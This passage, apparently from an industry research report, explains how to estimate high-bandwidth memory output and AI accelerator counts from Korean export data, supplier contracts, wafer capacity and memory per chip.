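where *x* is HBM's share of the weight. Suppose a kilogram of mobile memory is worth a tenth as much as a kilogram of HBM, and a province's exports average a quarter of the HBM value. HBM then makes up a sixth of the weight and two-thirds of the value. If mobile memory is worth a fifth as much as HBM, the same average means that HBM makes up only a quarter of the value. The method therefore needs a good figure for mobile memory, and outsiders rarely have one.

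Rising memory prices have made it harder to identify HBM by its value per kilogram. TrendForce's *South Korea Chip Export Volume Falls Yet Revenue Surges* (2026) reports that a 16-gigabit DDR5 server chip cost $42, seven times its price a year earlier, and was worth more per gram than gold. That is $21 per gigabyte, well above TrendForce's average HBM price of $13.36 for 2026. The export figures list ordinary DRAM separately, but mobile memory comes from the same factories and has presumably risen in price too. An analyst who used a 2024 threshold for value per kilogram would now count some mobile memory as HBM.

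### Bernstein's estimate for the third quarter of 2026

The brokerage Bernstein estimated Samsung's and SK Hynix's HBM revenue for July to September 2026 from provincial export data. It used South Chungcheong's HBM exports for Samsung, and those of North Chungcheong and Gyeonggi for SK Hynix (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). The estimates were $8.7 billion for Samsung, up 33% from the previous quarter, and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix, up 11%. On these estimates, Samsung would have overtaken SK Hynix for the first time in the current HBM boom.

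The companies' own results don't show whether it did. SK hynix (2026) announced total revenue of 104.6 trillion won for the quarter but didn't give HBM revenue. Bernstein's figure would be about a tenth of that total. Samsung's disclosures are consistent with 33% growth if its revenue from older generations fell by a little over a quarter, but they are also consistent with much faster growth.

A better test is to divide each company's second-quarter revenue, as implied by Bernstein's growth rates, by Counterpoint's figure for its market share that quarter. The two resulting estimates of the world market should match.

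| | Samsung | SK Hynix |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein's estimate, Q3 2026 | $8.7 billion | $7.6 billion |
| Growth from Q2 | 33% | 11% |
| Implied revenue, Q2 2026 | $6.5 billion | $6.8 billion |
| Counterpoint's share, Q2 2026 | 33% | 50% |
| Implied world market, Q2 2026 | $19.8 billion | $13.7 billion |

The two results differ by $6.1 billion, so Bernstein's figures and Counterpoint's shares cannot both be right. At $13.36 per gigabyte, the difference is about 460 million GB, enough memory for 1.6 million accelerators with 288 GB each.

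Bernstein's implied figure for SK Hynix has some outside support. The Visible Alpha estimate for the second quarter was $6.2 billion, about 10% lower, though analysts who contribute to such estimates may be looking at the same export data. The Samsung figure has less support. If the world market was $19.8 billion and SK Hynix held 50% of it, SK Hynix's revenue would have been $9.9 billion, about 45% more than Bernstein implies.

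Samsung's management implied a share of about 38% for the third quarter, which also suggests that Bernstein's figure is too high. If Micron kept its 18%, SK Hynix had 44%, and its $7.6 billion implies a world market of $17.3 billion. Samsung's share of that would be $6.6 billion, compared with Bernstein's $8.7 billion. Bernstein's figures would give Samsung about 44% of the market, and management would have had good reason to tell investors if its share were that large.

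### Where the estimate probably goes wrong

Bernstein's method assumes that the HBM a province exports in a quarter belongs to one company and becomes that company's revenue in the same quarter. The most obvious flaw is that it counts Samsung's exports from Gyeonggi as SK Hynix's. Correcting this would lower SK Hynix's estimated revenue and perhaps raise Samsung's, which would take the estimate further from Counterpoint's market shares, so the flaw can't explain why the two conflict.

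Removing mobile memory from Samsung's total would lower its revenue, which is the right direction, but the September data suggest there was little to remove. Samsung's exports that month were worth about four times as much per kilogram as SK Hynix's, which would be unlikely if South Chungcheong's figures included a lot of mobile memory. Bernstein read the gap as a sign of Samsung's strength in HBM4. However, HBM4's price premium is far too small to produce a fourfold difference, so SK Hynix's provinces were probably also exporting a lot of cheaper memory. TrendForce had reported in June that SK Hynix moved some capacity to DDR5 and LPDDR5 after problems with HBM4 delayed customer approval, and some of the LPDDR5 may have been exported in the MCP category. If Bernstein didn't allow for this, its SK Hynix figure is too high as well.

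That leaves timing, which looks like the most likely problem for Samsung's second quarter. Customs counts a stack when it leaves Korea, while Samsung records the revenue when the sale is complete under the contract, which may be weeks later. South Chungcheong's exports were 11% lower in September than in June, yet Bernstein's figures show Samsung's revenue rising by a third from the second quarter to the third. June exports must therefore have been much higher than those in April and May. If exports in July and August were midway between the June and September levels, Samsung exported about $3.1 billion in June, nearly half of its second-quarter total. If Samsung booked any of that in July, the export-based figure for the second quarter would be too high.

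Timing probably can't account for the whole difference. Samsung's second-quarter revenue would have to be about $4.5 billion to match Counterpoint's ratio between the companies. That would mean Samsung booked roughly two-thirds of its June exports in the following quarter. Counterpoint may also have underestimated Samsung's revenue in the quarter when the company's HBM4 sales were starting to grow.

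Adding Bernstein's two implied figures and leaving 18% for Micron gives a world market of about $16 billion, with Samsung at 40% and SK Hynix at 42%. Counterpoint's shares and the SK Hynix estimates give $12 billion to $14 billion. A second-quarter market of $13 billion to $16 billion seems reasonable. That range is too wide for a precise accelerator count, but it rules out the $20 billion that an analyst would get from Samsung's exports and Counterpoint's share alone.

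### January 2025 and the trouble with single months

SK Hynix's MCP exports fell to $1.29 billion in January 2025, down 29.8% from December, according to KED Global. Korea's MCP exports to Taiwan fell more sharply, from $2.03 billion to $994 million, the lowest since May 2024. Exports from Samsung's plants dropped 62.3%. Analysts quoted at the time took the figures as evidence that HBM had become seasonal, and one expected SK Hynix's HBM shipments to fall by more than 10% over the quarter.

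Some of the fall occurred because Lunar New Year came at the end of January that year, leaving fewer working days. SK Hynix's exports per working day fell by 19.3%. Chinese stockpiling had also inflated December's exports, at least for Samsung. Even after the fall, SK Hynix's January exports were more than double their level a year earlier.

SK Hynix's total exports fell by about $550 million, while MCP exports to Taiwan fell by more than $1 billion. Unless SK Hynix redirected a lot of memory from Taiwan to other countries, it can't have caused all of the fall in exports to Taiwan, and Samsung must account for much of the rest.

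Accelerator output doesn't seem to have fallen with memory exports. Nobody outside the industry has a monthly count, but Epoch AI estimates that the four big American designers used about $4.9 billion of HBM in the last quarter of 2024 and $5.6 billion in the first quarter of 2025. Part of that increase could reflect more memory in each chip. But packaging was limiting production at the time, so a month of lower memory deliveries could have reduced stocks without reducing the number of accelerators made.

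An analyst who used January's exports to Taiwan to measure production would have concluded that production had halved. DIGITIMES reported that by August 2025, MCP exports were climbing sharply and a growing share of HBM exports was going to Taiwan.

In September 2026, by contrast, HBM exports rose 45% from August, compared with 29% for all chips, and those from SK Hynix's provinces almost doubled. If its July exports matched August's, SK Hynix made about half of its third-quarter exports in September. Annualizing September's exports would therefore give far too high a rate, while annualizing August's would give one that is too low. Adding up at least three months removes most of this bunching, though a very large final month can still put some of the next quarter's revenue into the current total.

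### From Taiwan to Malaysia

Taiwan's share of Korean memory exports rose from 6.6% in 2022 to 28.6% in 2025, according to Bank of Korea figures reported in *AI가 바꾼 반도체 지도…韓 반도체 수출도 중국서 대만으로 이동* (박, 2026). The bank attributes the rise to memory bound for TSMC and Nvidia's chips. The figures cover all memory, but a shift this large would be hard to explain without HBM.

Malaysia has also become an important destination, taking 22% of Korea's HBM exports in September 2026. Bernstein believes SK Hynix shipped much of this. Intel's packaging complex in Penang may be one reason. 권 (2026) reports in *인텔 "메모리 3사 HBM 검증 완료"…2027년 'EMIB-T' 본격 양산* that a new plant there began early operation in 2026 and that Intel has validated HBM from three memory makers for very large packages. Intel has started initial production for the first customer of EMIB-T, its newest packaging technology, but doesn't plan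 volume production until 2027.

That schedule makes it hard to attribute the whole 22% to Intel. The shipments may include memory for Intel's older packaging lines, stock for later use, or goods passing through Malaysia to another country. If SK Hynix's provincial figures contain a lot of mobile memory, some of that may have gone to Malaysia too. Customs records list the destination country but not the buyer or the use.

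Because of the change, exports to Taiwan are no longer a good proxy for total HBM exports when estimating the number of accelerators. If all of September's shipments to Malaysia were HBM bound for accelerators, an analyst who counted only exports to Taiwan would have missed more than a fifth of Korea's supply.

### HBM that leaves no Korean record

The largest gap in the Korean records is Micron's output, because the company makes its HBM outside Korea, mainly in Taiwan and Japan. Stacks made in Taiwan can go to TSMC without crossing a border. Analysts usually allow for Micron by dividing the Korean total by the combined market share of SK hynix and Samsung. With Micron at 18%, that means dividing by 0.82. The same Korean exports would give a world total about 13% higher if Micron's true share were 25% than if it were 15%.

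Micron's share may well change soon. *美 마이크론, HBM 생산능력 2배 확대…삼성·SK 격차 줄인다* (권, 2026) reports that Micron had capacity for 40,000 to 50,000 HBM wafers a month in 2025 and planned to add as many as 60,000 more by the end of 2026. If Micron fills those lines faster than its rivals expand, an analyst who keeps assuming an 18% share will underestimate world output, even with perfect Korean data.

HBM can also leave Korea under other codes. If a company packages a stack with a processor in Korea, the stack leaves as part of the finished chip and doesn't appear in the MCP category. Korean records will also show fewer finished stacks once SK Hynix starts production at its Indiana plant, where it broke ground in August 2026, even if the company is making more HBM than before. *Why SK hynix's 'Made in USA' HBM starts in Korea* (Moon, 2026) describes a supply chain that begins in Korea, so SK Hynix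 will export parts for assembly into stacks in the United States.

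## Forecasting output from supply contracts and wafer capacity

Company accounts and export records cover memory that has already shipped. To estimate output a year or more ahead, analysts look at the contracts memory makers have signed, which indicate who will buy the memory, and at how many wafers their factories can process, which indicates how much they could make.

The commitments that become public vary in how firmly they bind the buyer and in how much they reveal about HBM.

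| Commitment | Does it bind? | Does it name HBM? | Published quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual HBM deals for 2027 (SK Hynix, Samsung) | Volume and price agreed, penalties unknown | Yes | None |
| Long-term agreements (SK Hynix and 14 customers) | Yes, through purchase commitments | Not separately | Over 50% of total capacity in 2027 and 2028 |
| Deposits under those agreements | They make it costly to back out | Not separately | None |
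| Letters of intent (OpenAI with Samsung and SK Hynix) | Normally not | No, only DRAM | Target of 900,000 wafer starts a month |
| Purchase obligations (Nvidia) | Partly | No, memory and other supplies together | None, only a total of $390 billion |

### Annual deals and sold-out supply

HBM makers take orders before production, according to Alpha Spread's *SK Hynix Inc*, a summary of the company's October 2025 earnings call. The main customers agree on a volume and a price for the following calendar year. SK Hynix had settled both for 2027 by 28 October 2026, according to 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영*. These commitments are the best ones for forecasting because they cover only HBM and a single year, but the company published neither the volume nor the price.

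TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung* reports that Samsung's HBM for 2027 is also sold out. Micron's management said only that contracts covered most of its 2027 HBM when it released its latest results.

"Sold out" means that every stack the supplier makes will have a buyer. The number of stacks is still unknown, and a supplier that planned to make fewer would sell out sooner. SK Hynix also uses the phrase loosely. Its management described DRAM and HBM as effectively sold out until 2029, but 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*, report that this claim includes volumes still under negotiation.

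On the same call, management said customers were requesting more than twice what the company can supply. Actual demand may be lower, because buyers who expect to receive less than they request have a reason to ask for too much. But even if requests were inflated by enough that a third of the volume wasn't needed, demand would exceed supply by about a third. Production therefore limits SK Hynix's shipments, at least for now, and a forecast of its HBM shipments has to start from what its factories can make.

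### Long-term agreements and deposits

A long-term agreement is a multi-year supply contract between a memory maker and a customer. SK Hynix had signed about ten by July 2026 and 14 by October. The usual term is five years, and some customers want longer. *SK하이닉스 "14곳과 장기공급계약…5년 넘는 계약도 요청* (권, 2026) reports that prices follow the market within a range agreed with each customer, and that deposits help ensure that purchase plans become orders.

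In July, SK Hynix executives declined to give the share of sales that the agreements covered. In October they said the agreements covered over half of total capacity in 2027 and 2028. That figure is for all of the company's memory, not just HBM. HBM was about 8% of its DRAM bits in 2025. At three times the wafer capacity per bit of other DRAM, HBM would have used about a fifth of the company's DRAM wafers. The agreements could therefore cover half of total capacity without including any HBM.

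SK Hynix's long-term agreements probably include some HBM, since management counted them towards its claim that HBM was sold out, but the annual HBM deals seem to be separate. The Investor's *Chipmaker secures five-year supply deals as HBM demand drives capacity expansion* reported after the July call that SK Hynix had finished negotiating about ten long-term agreements while talks on 2027 HBM volumes and prices were still going on.

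The agreements are better evidence about later years, because they give the company a reason to build plants. TrendForce (2026), citing Reuters, reports that SK Hynix raised its planned capital spending for 2026 to between 45 and 50 trillion won, from 30 trillion in 2025. A deposit makes it more likely that a customer will still want the memory when a new plant opens. Even if the company published the deposit, an analyst couldn't calculate the volume ordered without also knowing the price and the fraction of the order that the deposit covered.

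### OpenAI's letters of intent

In October 2025, OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix to secure memory for Stargate, its data-centre programme. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025) put their value at more than 100 trillion won, or $71.3 billion, over four years. The companies announced a target of 900,000 DRAM wafer starts a month, more than double world HBM capacity, according to the same article.

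DRAM wafers can also become server or phone memory, so the target isn't necessarily the enormous HBM order that comparison suggests. In its announcement, OpenAI describes the 900,000 wafers as the two suppliers' planned production and doesn't commit to buying them all.

*Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies* (Jie, 2026) reports that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman returned to South Korea a year later, at the start of November, and still needed to secure enough memory chips and raise billions of dollars. He met about 50 Samsung executives and had lunch with SK's chairman, but according to TechRadar neither company announced a new memory deal. OpenAI may have undisclosed supply arrangements, and other companies will buy much of its HBM and supply it inside accelerators. No public evidence justifies adding the letters to a forecast of HBM output.

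### Nvidia's purchase obligations

Buyers disclose commitments too. In its quarterly report for May to July 2026, Nvidia (2026) listed $279 billion of supply and capacity commitments, up from $119 billion three months earlier:

| Nvidia's fiscal year (ends in January) | Supply and capacity commitments |
|---|---|
| Rest of 2027 | $92 billion |
| 2028 | $87 billion |
| 2029 | $88 billion |
| 2030 and later | $12 billion |

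Shilov reports that the total had reached $390 billion by November. A year earlier, it was $50.3 billion, according to a filing quoted in *Primary documents*, an online collection of company documents. The earlier commitments were nearly all due by the end of fiscal 2027, while the newer ones run for several years, so the almost eightfold rise doesn't mean that Nvidia will get eight times as much memory. The first 18 months of the July 2026 schedule come to $179 billion, about three and a half times the $50.3 billion.

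Nvidia describes the commitments as primarily for memory and manufacturing facilities. It can cancel, reschedule or adjust some of them before placing firm orders, though it may have to pay to do so. The total also covers parts unrelated to memory. In a November press release, Nvidia (2026) announced agreements with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics for substrates, the small circuit boards at the base of a chip package.

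Nvidia's supply commitments rose by $160 billion between April and July. Nvidia attributed the increase mainly to memory, as 정 (2026) reports in *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달*, but other purchases could still account for much of it. Some coverage has treated the whole increase as memory orders. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* reports memory commitments of up to $160 billion, including a pact with SK Hynix. Not all of the memory is HBM, because Nvidia also buys GDDR for its graphics cards and LPDDR for its server processors.

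The size of the HBM market limits how much of Nvidia's supply commitments could be for HBM. World HBM revenue was around $13 billion to $16 billion in the second quarter of 2026. If quarterly revenue then rose by half from the top of that range, to $24 billion, two quarters would bring in $48 billion. Nvidia's commitments for the last two quarters of its fiscal year were $92 billion, so at least $44 billion would be for something other than HBM delivered in that period. The true amount is probably much larger, because Nvidia doesn't buy all the HBM.

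Price changes make dollar figures for later years even harder to convert into gigabytes. $10 billion buys about 750 million GB of HBM at TrendForce's average price for 2026, but about 340 million GB at its forecast price for 2027. Adding Nvidia's commitments to SK Hynix's agreements would also count the pact between the two companies twice.

### From wafers to stacks

Wafer capacity gives a physical quantity to work from. The calculation is:

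*stacks = wafers × good DRAM dies per wafer × stacking yield ÷ dies per stack*

Memory makers keep private both the number of good dies (those that pass testing after the wafer is finished) and the stacking yield (the share of assembled stacks that work). Research firms estimate the inputs and sell the results. For example, SemiAnalysis' *Accelerator & HBM Model* lists wafer starts and gross dies per wafer (the number before testing) for all three suppliers. SemiAnalysis builds one estimate from capacity and another from shipments, then reconciles them.

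Micron's twelve-die HBM3E makes a good example because the result can be compared with its revenue. For wafers, take 45,000 a month, the middle of the reported range for 2025. Each stack holds 36 GB, or 3 GB per DRAM die. The other two values here are assumptions. If a die is about 11 millimetres square, roughly 520 fit on a standard 300-millimetre wafer, and 400 good dies allows for just under a quarter of them failing. For stacking yield, take 80%:

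*45,000 × 400 × 0.80 ÷ 12 = 1.2 million stacks a month*

That is about 43 million GB a month, or 130 million GB a quarter. Micron's HBM revenue was close to $2 billion in June to August 2025, which implies a price of about $15 per gigabyte. This price is plausible and a little above TrendForce's average for 2026. It suggests that the result isn't wrong by a factor of two, but it doesn't confirm the two assumed values, because a lower yield combined with a few more wafers would fit equally well.

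Errors in the two yields multiply. With 350 good dies per wafer and a stacking yield of 70%, the same wafers would make about 920,000 stacks, 23% fewer. SK Hynix reported in October that HBM4 yields were above plan and that it had raised its target. It gave no percentage, so an analyst knows only which way to adjust the estimate.

Stack height affects the yield as well as the number of dies needed, because one bad connection can ruin a whole stack. If each die has a 98.2% chance of being joined correctly, about 80% of twelve-die stacks will work, and about 86% of eight-die stacks. For the same 45,000 wafers:

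| Dies per stack | Stacking yield | Stacks a month | GB a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 80% | 1.20 million | 43 million |
| 12 | 60% | 0.90 million | 32 million |
| 8 | 86% | 1.94 million | 47 million |

Moving from twelve dies to eight gives over 60% more stacks but only about 8% more memory. Forecasting in gigabytes is therefore safer than forecasting in stacks, especially now that SK Hynix's supply plans allow for some customers switching from twelve-die HBM4 to eight-die HBM4E, the next version. 董 reports that the company's management expects larger dies to make up for much of the capacity lost by stacking fewer of them. For example, if each HBM4E die held 4 GB, an eight-die stack would hold 32 GB, compared with 36 GB for a twelve-die HBM4 stack.

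In the main example, each wafer yields 960 GB of finished HBM. At that rate, OpenAI's 900,000 wafers a month would make 864 million GB if they all became HBM, almost three times what the whole industry shipped per month in the second quarter of 2026. A wafer's worth of HBM sells for nearly $13,000 at TrendForce's 2026 price, so the reported $71.3 billion would pay for only about 116,000 HBM wafers a month over four years. Spread over the full 900,000 wafers a month for the same period, it comes to $1,650 per wafer.

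### The delay inside the factory

Turning a wafer into finished HBM stacks takes months. The factory first builds the memory cells and wiring layer by layer, as for ordinary DRAM. For HBM it must also make the through-silicon vias, grind the wafer thin enough to expose them, and then cut, stack and test the dies.

If it takes six months to turn a wafer into finished stacks, the stacks finished in 2027 come from wafers started between July 2026 and June 2027. The capacity a supplier reaches at the end of 2027 therefore has no effect on that year's output. SK Hynix plans to have M15X, its new plant in Cheongju, at maximum capacity by the end of 2026, which would not fully increase its output of finished stacks until the middle of 2027.

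Ignoring the delay between starting wafers and finishing stacks could make a forecast of Micron's 2027 output about 17% too high. Its planned increase of up to 60,000 HBM wafers a month would bring its total to about 105,000 by the end of 2026. At 960 GB per wafer, a full year at that rate gives 1.21 billion GB for 2027. But if capacity rose steadily from 45,000 wafers a month in July 2026 to 105,000 in December, the stacks finished in the first half of 2027 would come from an average of 75,000 wafers a month, and the year's total would be 1.04 billion GB.

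We can scale this estimate up to the world with a forecast of market shares. UBS expects Samsung to ship 41% of HBM bits in 2027 and SK Hynix 39%, according to 권, which leaves 20% for Micron and any smaller suppliers. If Micron has all of that, world output would be about 5.2 billion GB, roughly 40% above the annual rate in the second quarter of 2026. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact number, since it depends on Micron installing everything it planned and filling every line.

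New buildings are even weaker evidence of future output than wafer capacity is. SK Hynix is building the shells of its next plants, including those at Yongin, earlier than planned, but it will open the clean rooms in stages and install equipment as demand requires. A completed building may therefore stay partly empty for years. Management also warned on the October call that more factories don't necessarily mean more supply, because advanced products such as HBM take more processing per bit.

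### SK Hynix's delayed HBM4

A factory with working equipment and plenty of orders may still produce less HBM than expected. Before a customer accepts a new generation of HBM in volume, it tests samples to check that they work with its processor. A supplier that fails this test, called qualification, can't use its capacity as planned.

In October 2025, SK Hynix expected to start shipping HBM4 that quarter and to expand in 2026, according to Quartr's *SK hynix (000660) Q3 2025 earnings summary*. The Star's *Nvidia supplier SK Hynix offers bullish outlook after record quarterly profit* (2025) reports that the company had just finished negotiating its HBM supply for 2026. An analyst could reasonably have forecast a large volume of HBM4 in the first half of 2026.

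TrendForce reported in June 2026 that SK Hynix had run into problems with HBM4's data signals, which delayed customer approval and pushed full volume production back to the third quarter. Nvidia had also changed the production schedule for Rubin, which uses HBM4. On SK Hynix's July call, managers blamed disappointing second-quarter results partly on high-value shipments that had slipped into the second half. They didn't name the product, but 박 and 권 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "10여개 고객과 5년 LTA"⋯AI 메모리 공급부족 장기화 전망[컨콜종합]*, took it to be HBM4.

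The Investor reports that mass-production shipments began in the second quarter, but chief financial officer Kim Woo-hyun said on the October call that production formally started in the third. Both could be right if the first shipments were small. Either way, the company shipped about 7% less HBM in the second quarter than analysts had expected.

SK Hynix was able to move some of the idle HBM capacity to DDR5 and LPDDR5 because HBM's DRAM dies and ordinary DRAM are made on similar production lines. The company lost little by switching because ordinary DRAM was so profitable. Its management expects the higher HBM4 prices agreed for 2027 to narrow the gap in profitability, which should give it less reason to switch again.

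TrendForce doesn't report how many wafers moved, but the effect of a given number can be estimated. At 960 GB per wafer, moving 10,000 wafers a month from HBM to ordinary DRAM removes 9.6 million GB of HBM a month, enough for about 33,000 accelerators with 288 GB each. It adds roughly 29 million GB of ordinary DRAM, because a bit of ordinary DRAM needs only a third as much wafer capacity as a bit of HBM. Total DRAM shipments would rise even though accelerator production might have to fall. Because stacks take time to make, HBM shipments would fall some months after the switch, when the supplier might already have moved the wafers back.

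The problem seemed to be over by October, when SK Hynix reported that it was shipping twelve-die HBM4 on the schedule agreed with customers. A forecast of its HBM4 output for all of 2026 might still be close if the second half makes up for the first, but a forecast for the second quarter would have been badly wrong.

### A forecast that came true

SK Hynix's forecast for 2025 was much more accurate. In January 2025, the company expected its HBM sales to more than double that year. In March, chief executive Kwak Noh-jung told shareholders that the year's supply was already sold out, according to Reuters' *SK Hynix says some customers brought forward orders ahead of US tariffs* (2025). The company later reported that HBM revenue had more than doubled.

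Much of that growth had already happened when the company made the forecast. SK Hynix sold about $4.2 billion of HBM in the last quarter of 2024. If it had 56% of the world market throughout 2024, its sales for the year were about $10.3 billion. Matching the last quarter's sales in every quarter of 2025 would have brought in $16.8 billion, a rise of 63%. To double its annual sales, the company needed average quarterly revenue only about 23% higher than in the last quarter of 2024, from customers who had already agreed to buy.

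"More than double" is also an easy target to meet because it sets no upper limit. An analyst who read it as exactly double would have had a minimum for 2025 revenue but no way to tell how far above it the company would finish.

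## Converting memory into accelerator counts

To turn an estimate of HBM output into a number of accelerators, an analyst needs three more figures: how much of the memory one designer gets, how much of it survives packaging, and how much each chip carries. The full formula is:

*accelerators = usable HBM × designer's share × packaging yield ÷ average HBM per accelerator*

Usable HBM is the memory, in gigabytes, available for accelerators during the period, excluding what other products use. The designer's share is a share of gigabytes, not of spending. Packaging yield is the share of packages that work after assembly.

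Suppose 500 million GB is usable and Nvidia gets 70% of it, or 350 million GB. At a packaging yield of 95%, about 333 million GB ends up in working accelerators. If each accelerator carries 250 GB on average, Nvidia has built about 1.33 million accelerators.

Epoch AI also accounts for packaging yield when it estimates memory use from chip numbers. It puts the yield at 95% to 99% for CoWoS-S and somewhat lower for CoWoS-L. Assuming 99% instead of 95% raises the accelerator count by only 4%. This formula should not include stacking yield if the supply figure comes from shipments, because memory makers ship only stacks that have passed their tests.

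### Gigabytes or stacks

The calculation also works in stacks instead of gigabytes, and the choice of unit depends mostly on the supply figure. Dividing revenue by a price per gigabyte gives gigabytes, which an analyst can add up across generations and stack heights. Stacks are better when the supply figure is already in stacks, or when the question is about one accelerator model. For example, a million of Nvidia's Rubin accelerators need eight million HBM4 stacks, and spare HBM3E can't replace missing HBM4 even if the total in gigabytes looks sufficient.

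The H100 has six memory positions, but one holds a dummy, so six million stacks are enough for 1.2 million H100s. An analyst who counted the positions in a photograph and divided by six would get 1 million, which is 17% too low. The H200 has real memory in all six positions and uses larger stacks, so it needs 20% more stacks than the H100 but 76% more gigabytes.

### How much memory each accelerator carries

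| Accelerator | Stacks | GB per stack | Total GB | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 5 | 16 | 80 | HBM3 |
| Nvidia H200 | 6 | 24 | 144 (141 advertised) | HBM3E |
| Nvidia B200 | 8 | 24 | 192 | HBM3E |
| Nvidia B300 | 8 | 36 | 288 | HBM3E |
| Nvidia Rubin | 8 | 36 | 288 | HBM4 |
| AMD MI355X | 8 | 36 | 288 | HBM3E |
| AMD MI455X | 12 | 36 | 432 | HBM4 |
| Google TPU v6e | 2 | 16 | 32 | HBM3 |
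| Google TPU v7 | 8 | 24 | 192 | HBM3E |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4 | 24 | 96 | HBM3 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 4 | 36 | 144 | HBM3E |

The AMD, Google and Amazon rows are commonly cited figures, and their totals are more reliable than their stack counts. Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Specs Breakdown* provides a rough check on the MI455X. It lists 31 TB of HBM4 for AMD's Helios rack, which has 72 accelerators, or about 430 GB each.

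Nvidia's June 2026 datasheet agrees with the table for Rubin, listing 288 GB per GPU and 20.7 TB for a rack of 72, which comes to the same amount per GPU. For the Blackwell boards, Nvidia lists 1.4 TB for eight B200s and 2.1 TB for eight B300s, or about 175 GB and 263 GB per GPU, which is less than the 192 GB and 288 GB that Epoch AI counts.

Nvidia probably disables or reserves part of the B300's memory, as it seems to do on a smaller scale with the H200. The memory maker still shipped all of it, so the conversion should use the full capacity. Dividing by the usable 263 GB instead of the full 288 GB would overstate the number of B300s by about 10%.

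HardverFokusz.hu's *Módosultak az NVIDIA Vera Rubin specifikációi* (2026) reports that Nvidia has since lowered the specified memory of its eight-GPU Rubin board from 2.3 TB to 2 TB, while the 72-GPU rack stayed at 20.7 TB. The new figure works out at 250 GB per chip, close to what seven 36 GB stacks would hold. The rounded board totals don't show whether each chip has one stack fewer, which would reduce its HBM use by an eighth, or whether Nvidia has only disabled some capacity, which would leave HBM use unchanged.

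Nvidia also sometimes counts dies instead of finished accelerators. In late 2025, chief executive Jensen Huang gave a figure of 6 million Blackwell GPUs, but according to Epoch AI, he counted the two dies in each package separately. Dividing HBM shipments by the memory in each package gives a number of packages, so the comparable figure is 3 million.

### Product mix

The average memory per accelerator has by far the largest effect on the result. Before packaging losses, 100 million GB is enough for 1.25 million H100s at 80 GB, about 709,000 H200s at 141 GB, or about 347,000 B300s at 288 GB.

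HBM shipments can therefore rise while chip counts fall. If Nvidia used 100 million GB in one quarter, all in H200s, and 150 million GB in the next, all in B300s, its memory use would grow by 50% but its accelerator output would fall from 709,000 to 521,000. Memory use would have to roughly double to keep output level.

A designer sells several models at once, so the average memory per accelerator must weight each model by its share of units. Nvidia usually describes its product mix in terms of revenue. In the quarter to October 2025, the B300 brought in about two-thirds of Blackwell revenue. Epoch AI's price ranges have midpoints of roughly $37,000 for a B200 and $43,000 for a B300. Dividing revenue by these prices gives the B300 about 63% of units. Because it carries more memory, it used about 72% of Blackwell's HBM. The average Blackwell therefore had about 253 GB.

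Confusing a model's share of chips with its share of memory can cause a sizeable error. If half of a designer's accelerators are H200s and half are B300s, they average 214.5 GB each, and 100 million GB is enough for 466,000 chips. If half of the memory goes into each model, the same amount is enough for 528,000, which is 13% more.

Another problem is that HBM data reveal little about chips that carry little memory, such as Google's TPU v6e. For the first quarter of 2026, Epoch AI estimates 310,000 TPU v7s and 131,000 v6es, with a range of 29,000 to 229,000 for the v6e. If the v7 figure is held fixed, moving from the bottom of that range to the top raises Google's total number of chips by 59% but its HBM use by only 11%. An analyst who knew Google's HBM purchases to within 10% would therefore still know almost nothing about how many v6es it had bought.

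Nvidia's product mix has a limited effect on the chip count for 2026. TrendForce's *Rubin Faces Delays; Blackwell to Drive 70%+ of NVIDIA High-End GPU Shipments* (2026) forecast in April that Blackwell's share of the company's high-end shipments would rise from 61% to 71%, while the combined share of Hopper (the H100 and H200 generation) and Rubin would fall. An error in the timing of Rubin hardly changes the count, because a Rubin and a B300 carry the same amount of memory. Mistaking Hoppers for Rubins changes it more. If all the Blackwells are B300s and the other 29% of shipments are Rubins, the average is 288 GB per chip. If the other 29% are H200s, the average is 245 GB, and the same amount of memory is enough for 17% more chips.

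### Separating the H100 from the H200

Nvidia never published separate sales figures for the H100 and the H200, although the newer chip has 76% more memory. Epoch AI estimates the split by assuming that the H200's share followed a logistic curve, an S-shape that starts slowly, climbs quickly and then levels off. A curve of this kind has the form:

*H200 share at time t = L ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))*

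*L* is the level at which the share settles, *k* sets how quickly it rises, and *t₀* is roughly the date when H200s reached half of Hopper shipments.

Epoch AI fits the curve to six pieces of evidence. Four are approximate H200 shares for particular quarters, and these are enough to work out how the memory in an average Hopper changed:

| Quarter | H200 share of Hoppers | Average GB | Hoppers from 100 million GB |
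|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2024 | 5% | 83 | 1.20 million |
| Q3 2024 | 25% | 95 | 1.05 million |
| Q4 2024 | 55% | 114 | 881,000 |
| Q1 2025 | 85% | 132 | 758,000 |

An analyst who kept assuming 80 GB per GPU would have overestimated the number of Hopper GPUs by about 4% in the second quarter of 2024 and by 65% in the first quarter of 2025.

The other two pieces of evidence are totals. Huang disclosed sales of 4 million Hoppers outside China through October 2025, which serves as a check on the shipment data. The total for H200s, about 2 million, is less direct. A US rule of January 2026 limits H200 exports to China to half of cumulative US sales, and Bloomberg reported that those exports could reach 1 million, which implies a total of 2 million. Reuters reported about 700,000 H200s in stock, so Epoch AI reads the total as 1.3 million shipped and 700,000 unsold. But a limit based on sales shouldn't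 include unsold chips, so the two reports don't fully support that split.

The quarterly shares are also uncertain. TrendForce described the H200's share in the third quarter of 2024 only as "limited", which Epoch AI interpreted as 25%. The figures for the next two quarters are based largely on TrendForce's expectations from September 2024. Still, moderate errors in the shares have only a small effect on the count. If the true share in the fourth quarter of 2024 was 45% or 65% instead of 55%, the number of Hoppers from a given amount of memory would change by 5% or 6%.

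Epoch AI draws many random curves, each with its own crossover date, transition speed and final level, and gives more weight to those that fit the six data points. For each quarter, it also draws the number of chips shipped from a range around its sales estimate. Each set of draws produces one possible total. The weighted median of these totals is the estimate, and the range that holds 90% of the weight is the uncertainty interval.

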